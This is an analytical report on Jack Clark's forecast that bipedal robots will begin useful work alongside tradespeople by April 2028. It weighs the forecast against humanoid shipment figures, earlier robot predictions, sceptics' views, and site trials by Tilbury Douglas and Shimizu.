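# Jack Clark's forecast that bipedal robots will work with tradespeople by April 2028

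## What Jack Clark predicted for April 2028

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Near the end of a public lecture at the University of Oxford on 20 May 2026, he made a short series of dated predictions. He predicted that in April 2028 bipedal robots, which walk on two legs and have to balance actively to stay upright, will "begin to do useful work in the real-world in partnership with human tradespeople". Tradespeople are skilled manual workers such as electricians, plumbers, carpenters, plasterers and heating engineers. The quotation comes from the text of the talk, which Clark published in his weekly newsletter as *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026).

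Clark was a technology journalist and then policy director at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic. He is now its Head of Public Benefit and leads the Anthropic Institute, a division that studies how advanced AI affects society. He has read and summarised AI papers as a hobby for ten years, but he is not a roboticist. HAI Lab (2026), the university research group that hosted him at Oxford, had advertised a lecture on how people can keep their mental autonomy in an age of powerful AI, and he gave the robots one sentence in the calendar. More than 400 people came, by HAI Lab's count. Most of the tickets were reserved for members of the university, according to Cosmos Institute's *The 2026 Cosmos Lecture* (2026), an advance notice from the nonprofit that ran the event with the lab.

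### The sentence and its shorter versions

Clark lightly edited the talk for readers, so he may have worded the prediction slightly differently in the lecture. *The Guardian* had reported it by 22 May, so he did include some version of it. *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* (2026), written by an attendee, highlights his predictions about biology, a Nobel Prize and AI that designs its own successor, but omits the one about robots.

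Other outlets repeated *The Guardian*'s version of the forecast, which is shorter than Clark's. Asharq Al-Awsat's reprint, *AI Will Help Make a Nobel Prize-Winning Discovery Within a Year*, reads "tradespeople will be helped by bipedal robots in two years". This version omits "begin", so it sounds as if tradespeople in general will have robot help by 2028, whereas Clark committed himself only to the first cases. It also omits "useful", which set a minimum standard that a publicity stunt would not meet. Clark's word "partnership" implied that the robot and the tradesperson each do part of the same job. "Helped" keeps some of that meaning, but it would also cover a robot that sweeps the floor after the tradespeople have left.

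TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) changes "tradespeople" to "workers", which broadens the forecast. A robot that loads parts next to an assembly-line worker in a car factory is assisting a worker, but it does not count under Clark's own wording because it is not working with a tradesperson.

The exact month probably matters less than the wording. Clark made predictions for November 2026, April and November 2027, and April and December 2028, and used the same five dates for a second list about his own life, which includes an AI tutor having taught him an entirely new skill by April 2028. The dates are so evenly spaced that they look more like slots he filled in than separate estimates for each item. Cosmos Institute's *Explore the future, or retreat from the present* (2026), the page that carries the video, uses the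 looser phrase "some scenarios for future progress", though Clark himself called them predictions. It would be pedantic to judge the forecast wrong if a robot started work in June 2028, but not if it started in 2030.

### Why he expects it

Clark argued from the progress of AI in general. He showed the audience the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines more than 40 tests of AI models, and described some of the achievements behind its rise. A model passed the bar exam in March 2023. AI systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and gold in 2025. Later, AI systems produced new mathematical proofs, and Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, found previously unknown flaws in software. He attributes all of these to one technology, whose performance improves fairly predictably as companies add computing power and data. Since companies are already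 spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing facilities, he regards some further progress as assured.

Everything on that list is work with text, code or symbols. Clark had no comparable data for robots on success rates at physical tasks, the number of machines at work, or the trend in their price. He attached no probability to the April 2028 item and didn't say how to judge whether it had come true. He was more exact about AI research, where he had more data. In an essay from shortly before the lecture, he put the chance that an AI system will be able to train its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to the summary in *Recursive self-improvement*, and supported the number with a collection of benchmarks.

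Clark's second mention of robots in the talk still suggests an argument for the forecast. He describes a "sudden maturation of robots as they gain brains" able to pilot their "existing, quite good bodies". On this view, the machines are nearly ready and what they lack is software, the part that AI companies are improving fastest. If that is right, a graph of general AI progress is some evidence about progress in robots.

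Clark's argument depends on two assumptions he did not defend. The first is that the robots' hands, balance and stamina will be good enough for trade work on a messy floor, which demands more than walking across a stage. The second is that AI's skill with text and code will carry over to physical work such as drilling.

### Whether the robots depend on self-improving AI

Clark's remark about brains and bodies comes from a passage on recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI system designs a better successor, which then designs a better one still. He expects robots to mature suddenly if that process takes off. But he predicts that robots will start work in April 2028, eight months before AI systems can design their own successors in December. Taken at face value, these dates mean that recursive self-improvement cannot explain the robots' arrival in April.

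He is not firm about that order, and by his account self-improving AI might arrive before the robots. Elsewhere in the lecture he says that AI able to build its successor could arrive "within the next two years, and possibly sooner", which would mean by May 2028. According to the attendee's notes, he also said that some people consider December 2028 a conservative date.

The forecast as he worded it does not seem to need self-improving AI. He ties self-improvement to a sudden maturation of robotics. A few robots beginning to do useful work would be a much smaller change, and ordinary progress in robot software might deliver it. If self-improving AI arrived in late 2027, it would raise the odds, but perhaps by less than one might think, because somebody would still have to build the robots, get them onto a site and find an electrician willing to work next to one, all within a few months. Robots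 in use across a whole trade by 2028 seem to depend much more on self-improving AI, because it is hard to see how that would happen on anything like the present course.

A month later, on the Bloomberg podcast *Odd Lots*, Clark distinguished two meanings of recursive self-improvement (The Transcript Desk, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*). In the weaker sense, an AI company's own tools make it more productive, and the gains compound. He said this was clearly happening. In the stronger sense, an AI system builds itself with no people involved, which he said had not happened. The weaker kind could speed up the writing and testing of robot software well before April 2028, whether or not the December prediction comes true.

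### What he has said elsewhere about robots and trades

Clark sounded sceptical fourteen months before Oxford, when the economist Tyler Cowen asked him where in the economy artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would have a significant effect last. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)* (2025), Clark guessed the trades, particularly their most artisanal parts. He mentioned electricians and plumbers and settled on gardening. He reasoned that customers want a particular person for their taste or reputation as well as their skill, which has little to do with dexterity.

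Later in the same interview, Clark said that whenever AI researchers try to move from the digital world to the real one, they meet "10,000 problems" that look like paper cuts but together prove fatal. He gave the example of self-driving cars, which showed promising early growth and then expanded slowly and with difficulty. He had also just read a paper on training human-like robot hands in which the best success rate was 60%, and said he would not buy a robot butler that held his baby with that reliability.

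Clark's answer about the trades hardly contradicts the forecast. "Last" gives an order but no date, and a robot that carries and holds things leaves the artisanal part of the job to the human. His argument about paper cuts is harder to reconcile with the forecast, because it directly challenges the expectation that progress on a screen will quickly lead to progress on a building site. In Oxford, Clark neither repeated that argument nor explained what had changed his mind.

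One possible explanation is that he distrusts his own caution. He told Cowen that he had consistently underestimated AI progress and might be doing so again. Earlier that month he had made a much bolder prediction to *Politico*, that the powerful AI systems of late 2026 or early 2027 would be able to operate drones or robots. The programmer Willison (2025), quoting *Politico*, wrote that he tends to ignore such hype from AI laboratories, which are raising money and trying to influence policy, but that Clark's newsletter made him take Clark more seriously. It seems fair to treat the robot forecast the same way, since Clark has an interest in people believing that AI moves fast but also follows the research closely.

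Clark said nothing more about robots in the conversation after the Oxford lecture. Brendan McCord, the founder of the Cosmos Institute, did not ask about them, and the attendee's notes record no audience questions about them. In the transcript that Cosmos Institute published, Clark said that AI laboratories are continually surprised by their own progress, and that Mythos had arrived before Anthropic was ready for it. If he is right, his forecasts should tend to place developments later than they happen. But the surprises he had in mind came from models that write and run code, not from robots.

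On *Odd Lots* in June he did not mention robots or manual trades either, but he did talk about how slowly a new technology spreads. He said that when electricity arrived, existing factories put in light bulbs, and it took a new generation of factories, designed around electric power, to transform the economy. That view is consistent with a first robot working on a site in 2028 and most firms doing without one for years.

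Clark writes about robots more often in the newsletter. At the end of June, Clark (2026) covered ENPIRE in *Import AI 463*. ENPIRE is software from researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA that puts physical robots through the loop of experiment and execution that software agents already use. He called it a crude form of self-improvement. In November, he wrote in *Import AI 480* about a thin glove from Meta that records finger forces and hand positions while a person handles objects, even when the object hides the fingers from a camera. In the same issue he discussed a 2016 NASA paper on building industry on the moon. The paper assumed that people would steer the robots from a distance, but Clark thought it likely that the robots could do more by themselves. That remark about robots on the moon is the closest he has come to saying how independent a working robot should be.

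He has also reported results that weigh against the forecast. One test ran general-purpose AI models, which handle text and images but weren't built for robots, on games and web tasks where acting too late means failing. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 36% of the tasks in real time, while models that reason at length got close to 70% or even 80% when the testers could pause the clock. Another test asked about things that pictures and video clips imply but don't show, such as whether one more book will fit on a shelf. People scored about 93% and GPT-6 Astra about 54%. Neither test involved a robot, but a tradesperson's assistant spends much of the day judging what fits and acting in time.

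Clark made his fullest statement on robots since Oxford on 17 October 2026, in the Per Jacobsson lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). He said that the advances seen in coding would also come to "science and robotics", and had already begun to, giving the example of AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He described the next phase of AI as an expansion into the physical world, with AI systems increasingly operating robots, and warned that the world would quickly run out of robots and scientific equipment unless it started building more. He did not mention bipedal robots, tradespeople or April 2028. A laboratory is also an easier place for a machine to work than a half-renovated house, because the people who run it can arrange everything around the equipment. The speech shows that he still expects AI to move into robots,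 but he has put a date on robots working with tradespeople only in the Oxford sentence.

### What would count as the forecast coming true

Clark did not specify a test for his forecast, so anyone judging it has to choose one. A few distinctions are enough to settle most of the hard cases.

A humanoid robot has a roughly human upper body, with arms and usually a head, but it may stand on legs or on wheels. Only the ones that walk on two legs are bipedal. If robots on wheels are helping plasterers all over Europe in April 2028, Clark will have been right about the larger point and wrong about the sentence. (Whether a building site calls for legs at all is a separate dispute.)

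Clark does not say in this sentence whether the robots will be autonomous or teleoperated, though his talk of robots gaining brains suggests that he has autonomy in mind. An autonomous robot chooses its own movements during the task, while a teleoperated one is steered wholly or in part by a person at a distance. Video often hides the difference, but it matters a great deal for usefulness, because a robot with a full-time remote driver moves the labour somewhere else without saving much of it.

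The last distinction is between a pilot and routine use. A pilot is a limited trial at a customer's site, before the customer has decided to use the robot routinely. The maker often sends its own engineers and may pay much of the cost. In routine use, the customer keeps using the robot because it is worth the money.

These distinctions give three readings of the forecast:

- **The pilot reading.** A bipedal robot does some part of a real job with a tradesperson, in a demonstration or a pilot. Teleoperation is acceptable.
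- **The repeated-work reading.** Bipedal robots do paid work beside tradespeople again and again, mostly autonomously, at a few sites.
- **The ordinary-use reading.** Bipedal robots are normal equipment across a trade, so that an electrician at an average firm would not be surprised to work with one.

Working with a tradesperson can involve very different tasks. When an electrician installs new lights in a kitchen under renovation, someone has to carry the cable and boxes in from the van, over dust sheets and past the other trades. Someone also holds each light fitting against the ceiling, shifting it slightly when asked, while the electrician fixes it. Drilling holes through the joists requires pushing hard without falling over or hitting a pipe. Usually one person feeds the cable through those holes while another pulls, and both have to feel when it snags. The electrician then strips the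 wires, connects each to the right terminal, and tests the circuit before anyone switches it on. The house is an unstructured environment, meaning that nobody has arranged it for a robot and it changes from day to day.

| Step | Pilot reading | Repeated-work reading | Ordinary-use reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry materials | Enough by itself | Needed | Needed |
| Hold a fitting | Enough by itself | Needed | Needed |
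| Drill | Enough by itself | Strengthens the case | Needed |
| Pull cable | Enough by itself | Strengthens the case | Needed |
| Connect | Not needed | Not needed | Probably needed for simple connections |
| Test | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Under the pilot reading, the forecast comes true if a robot carries boxes in from the van for one afternoon, even if a remote operator helps it over the doorstep. The repeated-work reading is much stricter, more because the robot has to do the job every day than because the job has more steps. The robot has to carry and hold things without supervision, in more than one house, for a customer who pays and then asks for it again. The work doesn't count as useful if the electrician has to spend the morning rescuing the robot.

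Before it came into ordinary use in the trade, the robot would probably have to drill, pull cable and make the simpler connections, because a small firm would be unlikely to buy an expensive machine that only fetches and holds things. It would also have to work in nearly any building its owner took it to. The electrician could still do all the testing, since a qualified person has to be responsible for the circuit and Clark predicted that robots would work with tradespeople, not replace them.

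Clark's words best fit the reading that requires repeated work. The word "begin" means the forecast doesn't require robots to be in ordinary use. But "useful work" would be an odd way to describe one afternoon's trial, and the plurals "robots" and "tradespeople" suggest more than one robot working with one person. A generous judge could still accept a pilot, because such work begins with pilots and Clark's wording is loose enough to allow it.

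## How many humanoid robots are in use, and how earlier forecasts fared

Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). The firm expects more than 50,000 for the whole year. It had estimated about 16,000 for 2025, more than 80% of them in China (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Humanoid robots are already in production, so Clark's forecast depends more on what people use them for.

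Five Chinese companies accounted for 86% of the shipments. Agibot, based in Shanghai, shipped about 9,700 robots, or 43% of the total, and Unitree more than 7,000, or 31%. Galbot had about 5%, UBTECH 4.4% and Leju Robotics 2.9%. Unitree's bestseller is the G1, a small biped that sells mostly for research and teaching.

### Why the counts differ

There is no agreed total. Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, counted about 19,100 shipments in the same six months, up from about 5,100, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance put shipments by Chinese makers alone at over 30,000. ChinaTechNews (2026) compared the three figures and was confident only that shipments were much higher than last year.

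One problem with the counts is that some include robots on wheels. Agibot counts its wheeled G series as humanoids. Unitree, which builds mainly bipeds, has complained about this for months, according to Xataka. It argues that a robot on wheels is not a humanoid, even if its head and torso look human, and says it has built 18,000 bipeds in all. Unitree has a commercial motive, since it would probably lead a ranking of bipeds alone. But Clark's forecast is about bipedal robots, so bipeds are the right thing to count when judging it.

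Counting wheeled robots can't explain the whole gap, because Counterpoint's figure for Unitree alone is about 1,100 higher than Smart Analytics Global's. The firms may be counting robots at different stages, such as production, shipment or sale. A robot can leave the production line well before it reaches a customer, and a shipped robot isn't always sold, since some Agibot models go to companies that rent them out for shows. For 2025, the research firm IDC put Agibot first with about 5,200 robots, and Unitree then announced that it had shipped more than 5,500, as CGTN (2026) reported.

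The number of bipeds shipped in the first half of 2026 is therefore between Unitree's 7,000 and Counterpoint's 22,000. Agibot's small X series also has legs, so 7,000 is certainly too low.

### What the robots do

Counterpoint also sorted the shipments by use, and Xataka gives the exact shares. Applied to 22,000 robots, they work out roughly as follows:

| Use | Share | Robots, first half of 2026 |
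|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Guiding and serving visitors | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |
| Everything else | 2.7% | 600 |

Data production means using robots to record examples that other robots can learn from. Agibot, for instance, runs a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" where people steer robots through tasks in rooms that include a mock convenience store, according to Hindustan Times.

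Manufacturing and logistics together accounted for about 3,900 robots. Construction and repair have no separate category, but if Counterpoint counted them under "everything else", they shared about 600 robots with every other unlisted use. A trial on a building site might also be counted under research. Based on these figures, probably no more than a few hundred robots were used near tradespeople, and the number could be close to zero.

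Even the 3,900 figure overstates the number of robots at work. Agibot's robots on electronics and car-parts production lines are G2s, which have wheels. UBTECH, which makes the two-legged Walker S and sells mainly to car and electronics factories, delivered only about 1,000 humanoids in the half-year. The number of new bipeds in industrial jobs may be closer to 1,000 or 2,000 than to 4,000.

Many of those jobs are also pilots. Wang, summarising a report by the research firm Interact Analysis, put 2025 production at more than 20,000 robots, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024. Customers were using only about 10% of the 2025 robots, or roughly 2,000, in real applications, and most of these projects were small tests of whether the idea worked. Adding these to Counterpoint's 3,900 gives roughly 6,000 humanoids in industrial or similar work by the middle of 2026. That sum is better treated as an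 upper limit, because it mixes two firms' definitions and includes the pilots.

TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports much more encouraging figures from Smart Analytics Global, with "industrial and commercial" uses making up more than 70% of shipments in the first half, up from about 50%. The difference may come mostly from the definition of "commercial". If it includes paid shows and visitor guides, Counterpoint's own categories also add up to about 70%. But TechRepublic mentions performance separately from industrial and commercial customers, so the two firms may really disagree. Counterpoint's finer categories are more useful here because some commercial uses, such as dancing at a trade fair, have nothing to do with Clark's forecast.

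Many of the 2025 orders in China came from state-owned enterprises, which wanted robots for power plants, data centres or entertainment, according to Morgan Stanley research reported by Fortune (2026). A state-owned company may buy robots partly to support national industrial policy, so its order is weaker evidence that the robots are useful than an order from a plumbing firm spending its own money. The Chinese government itself warned of a possible bubble.

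### A long record of early forecasts

People have been predicting useful general-purpose robots for more than forty years. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) collected published predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive and plotted each against the year it was made, under the heading "Robotics is always about a decade away". In 1983 a Wall Street analyst told *TIME* that the real market for personal robots was ten years off, and in 2005 South Korea's minister of information and communication predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020, but neither prediction came true.

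One kind of home robot that did sell in large numbers looked nothing like a person, which is relevant to a forecast that specifies legs. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who began building humanoids at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992, co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, by his count in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

Robot makers' promises are closer to Clark's forecast because they concern work and cover only the next year or two. Tesla's promises for its humanoid robot, Optimus, are the best documented. In April 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said Optimus would be working in the company's factories by the end of that year and that other companies would receive robots in 2025. By July he had pushed the dates back, to 2025 for useful robots inside Tesla and "hopefully" 2026 for high production for other companies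 (Morris, 2024).

Tesla also missed the revised dates. In January 2025 Musk spoke of building roughly 10,000 robots that year, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). Fortune (2025) summarised the aim as several thousand, and Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025) gave it as 5,000. Tesla was far behind all of these targets, having built only a few hundred robots after nearly eight months. In January 2026 Musk admitted that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories.

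One later promise has held up better. In October 2025 Musk said he hoped to start mass production of Optimus by the end of 2026, according to *Tesla's Elon Musk Scales Down Optimus Production Plan and Robotaxi Expansion Target* (Sun, 2025). A year later Tesla announced that production had begun on its high-volume lines in Fremont, California, but gave no number of robots. The first ones go to an internal programme that collects training data before Tesla gives robots productive jobs in its own factories, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus el mismo día* (2026).

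Musk now expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027, and says nobody should expect large sales that year. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Musk told investors Tesla still had to solve problems with the robot's AI, mechanical reliability and working life, and that Tesla's executives named the hands as the most difficult hardware. The expected wait for outside customers was between eight and twenty months in April 2024, and two and a half years later it is still about fourteen months.

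Other companies have made bold claims for 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said in January that humanoids would match human ability within the year, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. With less than a month to go, that looks clearly wrong. Yao Maoqing, a senior vice-president at Agibot, said the industry would move this year from technical trials to large-scale commercial use, in an interview in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Agibot has scaled up its factories, but more than 60% of the humanoids that all makers shipped in the first half went to entertainment, data production and research. For Yao's forecast to come true, commercial use would have to grow sharply in the second half.

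Over the past two years, forecasters have been much too hopeful about what humanoids would do, but at least some have underestimated how many there would be. The research firm TrendForce expected China's output to grow by up to 94% in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. Applying that rate to Counterpoint's figure of 16,000 robots worldwide in 2025 gives about 31,000 for 2026, but makers had already shipped 22,000 by the end of June.

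### What this record can show about a two-year forecast

The record of earlier forecasts gives good reason to doubt that humanoids will soon be widespread, as the 1983 and 2005 predictions claimed and as the ordinary-use reading of Clark's forecast implies. It is weaker evidence against the much smaller claim that they will "begin to do useful work", since a prediction of a robot in every Korean home could fail even if some homes had one.

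Tesla's record is a better guide to how long the final stage takes. Musk's date for outside deliveries has slipped from 2025 to the end of 2027, a delay of two to three years on a target that was originally less than two years away. A similar delay would push Clark's forecast to 2030 or 2031. However, Tesla is one company with an unusually optimistic chief executive, and each of his promises depended on one product. Clark's forecast comes true if any maker, in any country, gets its bipeds working with people in any trade. Clark also doesn't sell robots, so he has less reason than Musk to name an early date.

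Bhamidipaty and colleagues accept that forecasts of robots have so far been too optimistic, but think the robots are now coming. They point to AI models that can control robots in unfamiliar settings, including some that weren't built for robots. Forecasters in 1983 and 2005 had no such models to consider, and production has grown roughly tenfold in a single year. If these changes remove the main obstacle, the earlier failed forecasts are a poor guide to what will happen now.

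This is easy to overstate, because robot makers have long had a persuasive story. In his yearly review of his own forecasts, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reproduces a slide from a 1998 talk of his and remarks that today's humanoid companies use pretty much the same sales pitch. AI has improved since 1998, but better AI does not by itself give a robot durable hands or keep it upright, and Musk listed reliability alongside AI as an unsolved problem.

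In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks also explains why people misjudge these dates. He separates the time needed to turn a research idea into a solid demonstration from the time needed to deploy a finished product at scale, and says that hype builds much faster than either happens. His example is the self-driving car. In 1987 he first saw a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich, and in 2012 he rode in a predecessor of today's Waymo taxis. Waymo now has permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

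That history is strong evidence against ordinary use by 2028, but much weaker evidence against the other readings of Clark's forecast. Brooks says working at scale is orders of magnitude harder than winning the "first few dozen satisfied customers", but a few dozen satisfied electricians would be enough for the forecast to come true under the repeated-work reading.

### What others expect by about 2028

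Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, expects more than Clark does. Hindustan Times reported in the second half of 2026 that he predicts that, in less than two years, a robot will be able to assemble others like itself. That would be by the end of 2028 at the latest. He argues that AI can already plan a long job, and that once a robot can reliably perform the separate movements, such as picking up a part or turning a screw, the AI can combine them into the whole task.

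This argument depends on the word "reliably". The same article says that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, and that dust, grease and the outdoors make it harder. It predicts that robots will start with low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps around the home. A robot that could assemble another robot would probably have hands good enough to hold a light fitting against a ceiling. But a half-renovated kitchen is harder to work in than an assembly line, where each part arrives in the same place every time.

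Brooks is the most detailed of the sceptics. In the January scorecard he predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He also predicts that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous for people to be near unless somebody invents new kinds of mechanical systems. If he is right about the danger, a biped could at most fetch and carry while the electrician kept well away, which would barely count as working together. He lists many other weaknesses, including batteries that last minutes and robots that need a person to lift them after a fall.

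Brooks's most relevant forecast, made in 2018, was that no robot in service before 2028 would be able to carry a package from a vehicle into a house and set it down inside the front door. In the summer of 2026 he declared himself right eighteen months early because he had seen no plausible demonstration, and he said such a robot would take a lot longer than the remaining eighteen months. This is almost the same job as carrying boxes in from an electrician's van, the easiest step in the kitchen example. Clark and Brooks disagree even about that step if the robot has to do it routinely and without help.

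Brooks deserves to be taken seriously, with some reservations. He has a reputation for pessimism, but by his own account his forecasts since 2018 have been slightly too optimistic. However, he grades his own forecasts, and he graded this one before its deadline. His company supplies mobile robots to warehouses and factories, so he is not a neutral judge of rival designs. One of his complaints in January, that the humanoid companies' robots had not demonstrated any practical work, was also too sweeping. By April, Agility Robotics' two-legged Digit was in commercial use in warehouses and at a Toyota plant in Canada, according to Electrek.

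Brooks also expects the meaning of "humanoid" to change. He thinks makers will replace legs with wheels and use simpler grippers, but everyone will still call these machines humanoid robots. The dispute between Unitree and Agibot suggests this shift has already begun.

Other sceptics doubt that the AI is ready. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, said in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful, according to *Media Monitor*. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which sells a humanoid, rejects the idea that more training data will be enough. At a robotics conference in China in 2026, most of an audience of thousands voted that humanoids would not replace most human workers by 2050, according to the roboticist Kenneth Goldberg in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*. The vote is weak evidence about Clark's forecast,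 since a person could reject mass replacement by 2050 and still expect some robots to be working with tradespeople by 2028.

Analysts mostly forecast quantities. Counterpoint predicted at the start of 2026 that more than 100,000 humanoids would be installed worldwide by 2027, with logistics, manufacturing and the car industry taking 72% of the new ones, according to Gizmochina (2026). The total now looks easy to reach, because if makers ship 50,000 in 2026 as expected, they will need to ship only about 34,000 more in 2027. The 72% share looks much harder to reach, since manufacturing and logistics took less than 18% in the first half of 2026.

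Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000 shipments in 2030, and IDC (2026) forecasts more than 510,000. Reaching those totals from 50,000 or 60,000 in 2026 requires growth of 70% to 80% a year, which would put 2027 shipments at around 90,000 to 100,000. If one in a thousand of those robots went to building or repair work, the trades would gain about 100 robots before April 2028. A first group of tradespeople would need very few robots, although Clark warned in Bangkok that the world would run out of them. About 100 could satisfy the repeated-work reading if they had legs and could do the job.

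## Humanoid robots on building sites in Britain and Japan

The humanoid robots that contractors have put on building sites so far mostly walk around and take pictures. In April 2026 the British contractor Tilbury Douglas announced that it had one on a live site, and in July the Japanese contractor Shimizu announced trials of another at the site of what will be Japan's tallest building. Both firms want to save time for site managers and engineers, but Clark's forecast was about tradespeople.

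### Douglas on its rounds

The British robot, Douglas, is a two-legged Unitree G1. It is 130 cm tall and weighs about 35 kg, according to *With any AI you need human oversight*, Construction Management's interview with Mark Buckle, Tilbury Douglas's technical director. Unitree's system controls the walking. An NVIDIA computer on the robot's back maps the surroundings and recognises objects, according to Bricks & Bytes Bulletin's *The Industry That Needs Humanoid Robots Most Is the Hardest One*.

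Buckle's team chose the job before they chose the robot. Site engineers were spending one to two hours a day walking round the site to photograph progress, compare it with the building's digital plan and note hazards. The work took up skilled people's time but needed little of their judgement.

On its round, Douglas climbs stairs, takes lifts, opens doors and takes pictures from exactly the same points each day, according to Điện tử Ứng dụng's *Robot hình người thu thập dữ liệu và quản trị*. Its LiDAR scanner measures distances with laser light and produces a "point cloud", millions of 3D coordinates that describe the building's shape. Software compares each scan with the previous day's and with the digital plan, and flags anything that looks out of place. The robot also looks for hazards such as trailing leads. People check its reports before anyone relies on them.

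Bricks & Bytes Bulletin reports that Douglas had been at work every day for ten weeks. Buckle said in the interview that the robot operates autonomously only in a test area at a site in Birmingham, and that everywhere else a handler walks with it and has "a big emergency stop button". It doesn't work at night or unsupervised. The company's announcement describes Douglas more broadly as capable of finding its own way around the site, and several outlets repeated this.

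Douglas handles no tools or building materials. It mainly helps site engineers, though electricians may also benefit when it spots a hazard such as a trailing lead. It does useful work on a real site, and may even do so repeatedly, but it does not satisfy the pilot reading of Clark's forecast, which requires the robot to work with a tradesperson.

### How long Douglas would take to pay for itself

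Tilbury Douglas (2026) expects the robot to save an average of 40 hours a month, which looks optimistic. In a month with 21 working days, a daily walk of one to two hours takes an engineer 21 to 42 hours. If one engineer does the walk, the robot would have to take over nearly all of it to save 40 hours, even if each walk takes two hours.

The robot cost £15,000, according to Tech Digest's *Tilbury Douglas deploys first humanoid robot on live construction site* (2026). If an hour of an engineer's time costs the company £25, 40 hours a month are worth £1,000, and the robot pays for itself in 15 months. At £35 an hour, it takes just under 11 months.

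This calculation leaves out the handler, who is probably the largest cost. If the handler earns as much as the engineer and walks with the robot for all 40 hours, the company saves nothing. If the robot needs a handler for half that time, the saving falls to £500 a month and the payback time doubles to 30 months. The company must also pay for software, spare batteries, repairs, insurance and transport between sites, and for the time people spend checking the reports.

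Even the purchase price is uncertain. Unitree lists the basic G1 at $13,500, or about £10,000, so £15,000 may include some of the added equipment. But when Construction Management asked how much the company had invested so far, Buckle compared the cost to "a normal family car", and a new one in Britain usually costs well over £15,000. At a price of £30,000 and a saving of £25 an hour, the company would need 30 months to recover the cost, even without a handler.

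Tilbury Douglas may still have good reasons to continue the trial. It is learning how to write risk assessments for a walking robot and how to insure one, and Buckle thinks the robot makes construction more attractive to students and graduates. Because these benefits help justify the trial, it is weaker evidence that the robot is worth its cost as a worker.

### Shimizu's patrols at Torch Tower

Shimizu's humanoid patrols the site of Torch Tower, beside Tokyo Station, with a camera in its hand. It follows a route that people chose in advance and walks at one metre per second, slightly slower than most people walk. Southeast Asia Construction's *Japanese contractor Shimizu carries out full-scale field trials of AI robots* (2026), the fullest English account of the announcement, describes the walking as autonomous.

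Shimizu is still exploring how AI models could analyse the robot's footage to shorten site inspections. DECN's *Shimizu Corp. to Full-Scale Implementation of Physical AI* (2026), from a Japanese construction newspaper, also lists this among the company's plans. For now, the robot seems mainly to carry a camera around.

Shimizu is also testing robots that paint, but these are arms separate from the humanoid, which doesn't paint. The arms learn by imitating human painters. Quirke (2026), in *Japan's Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site*, describes this learning as still to come, while Southeast Asia Construction and DECN both describe painting trials as already under way.

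By the same questions as for Douglas, then, Shimizu's humanoid handles only a camera, walks by itself along a fixed route, and helps the people who manage the site. The painting arm is closer to a trade, because it does part of a painter's job, but it has no legs. (Shimizu calls the patrol robot a humanoid, which doesn't by itself guarantee legs either.)

Shimizu's older construction robots each repeat one programmed job, and the company wants machines that can do several. It chose humanoids because sites change daily and people still do most of the work by hand, so a human-shaped robot might eventually be able to do many of the same jobs. Shimizu also wants to record the techniques of its ageing skilled workers. It has not published a date for any of these goals that would support Clark's forecast.

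### Patrol robots with four legs or wheels

A contractor that only wants pictures can use a four-legged robot instead of a biped. In December 2022 the British contractor Mace was already testing one with a laser scanner in a cargo tunnel at Heathrow Airport, according to *Mace And Heathrow Airport Employ Robotic Dog* (2022). Douglas does much the same job on two legs, with more analysis of the results.

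Japanese firms seem to be making the same choice. In 2025, Kajima, another large contractor, began commercial use of four-legged robots that photograph and map its sites, according to VOV's *Nhật Bản triển khai robot AI vật lý vào thực tế*. Shimizu plans to introduce a four-wheeled robot in December 2026 to support site supervisors. The robot will use AI to point out problems in its pictures and mark each part of the drawings as finished, in progress or not started. In July, Shimizu was still exploring this kind of analysis for its humanoid.

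Kawada Industries, a Japanese bridge builder, is developing a four-legged patrol robot with the robotics company Highlanders. Mynavi News' *川田工業とHighlanders、4足歩行ロボ×AIで建設現場を可視化* (2026) reports that the two firms will test it on a full-size model of a bridge and take it to real sites in the fiscal year that starts in April 2027. Kawada chose a four-legged robot even though its parent group has a humanoid of its own.

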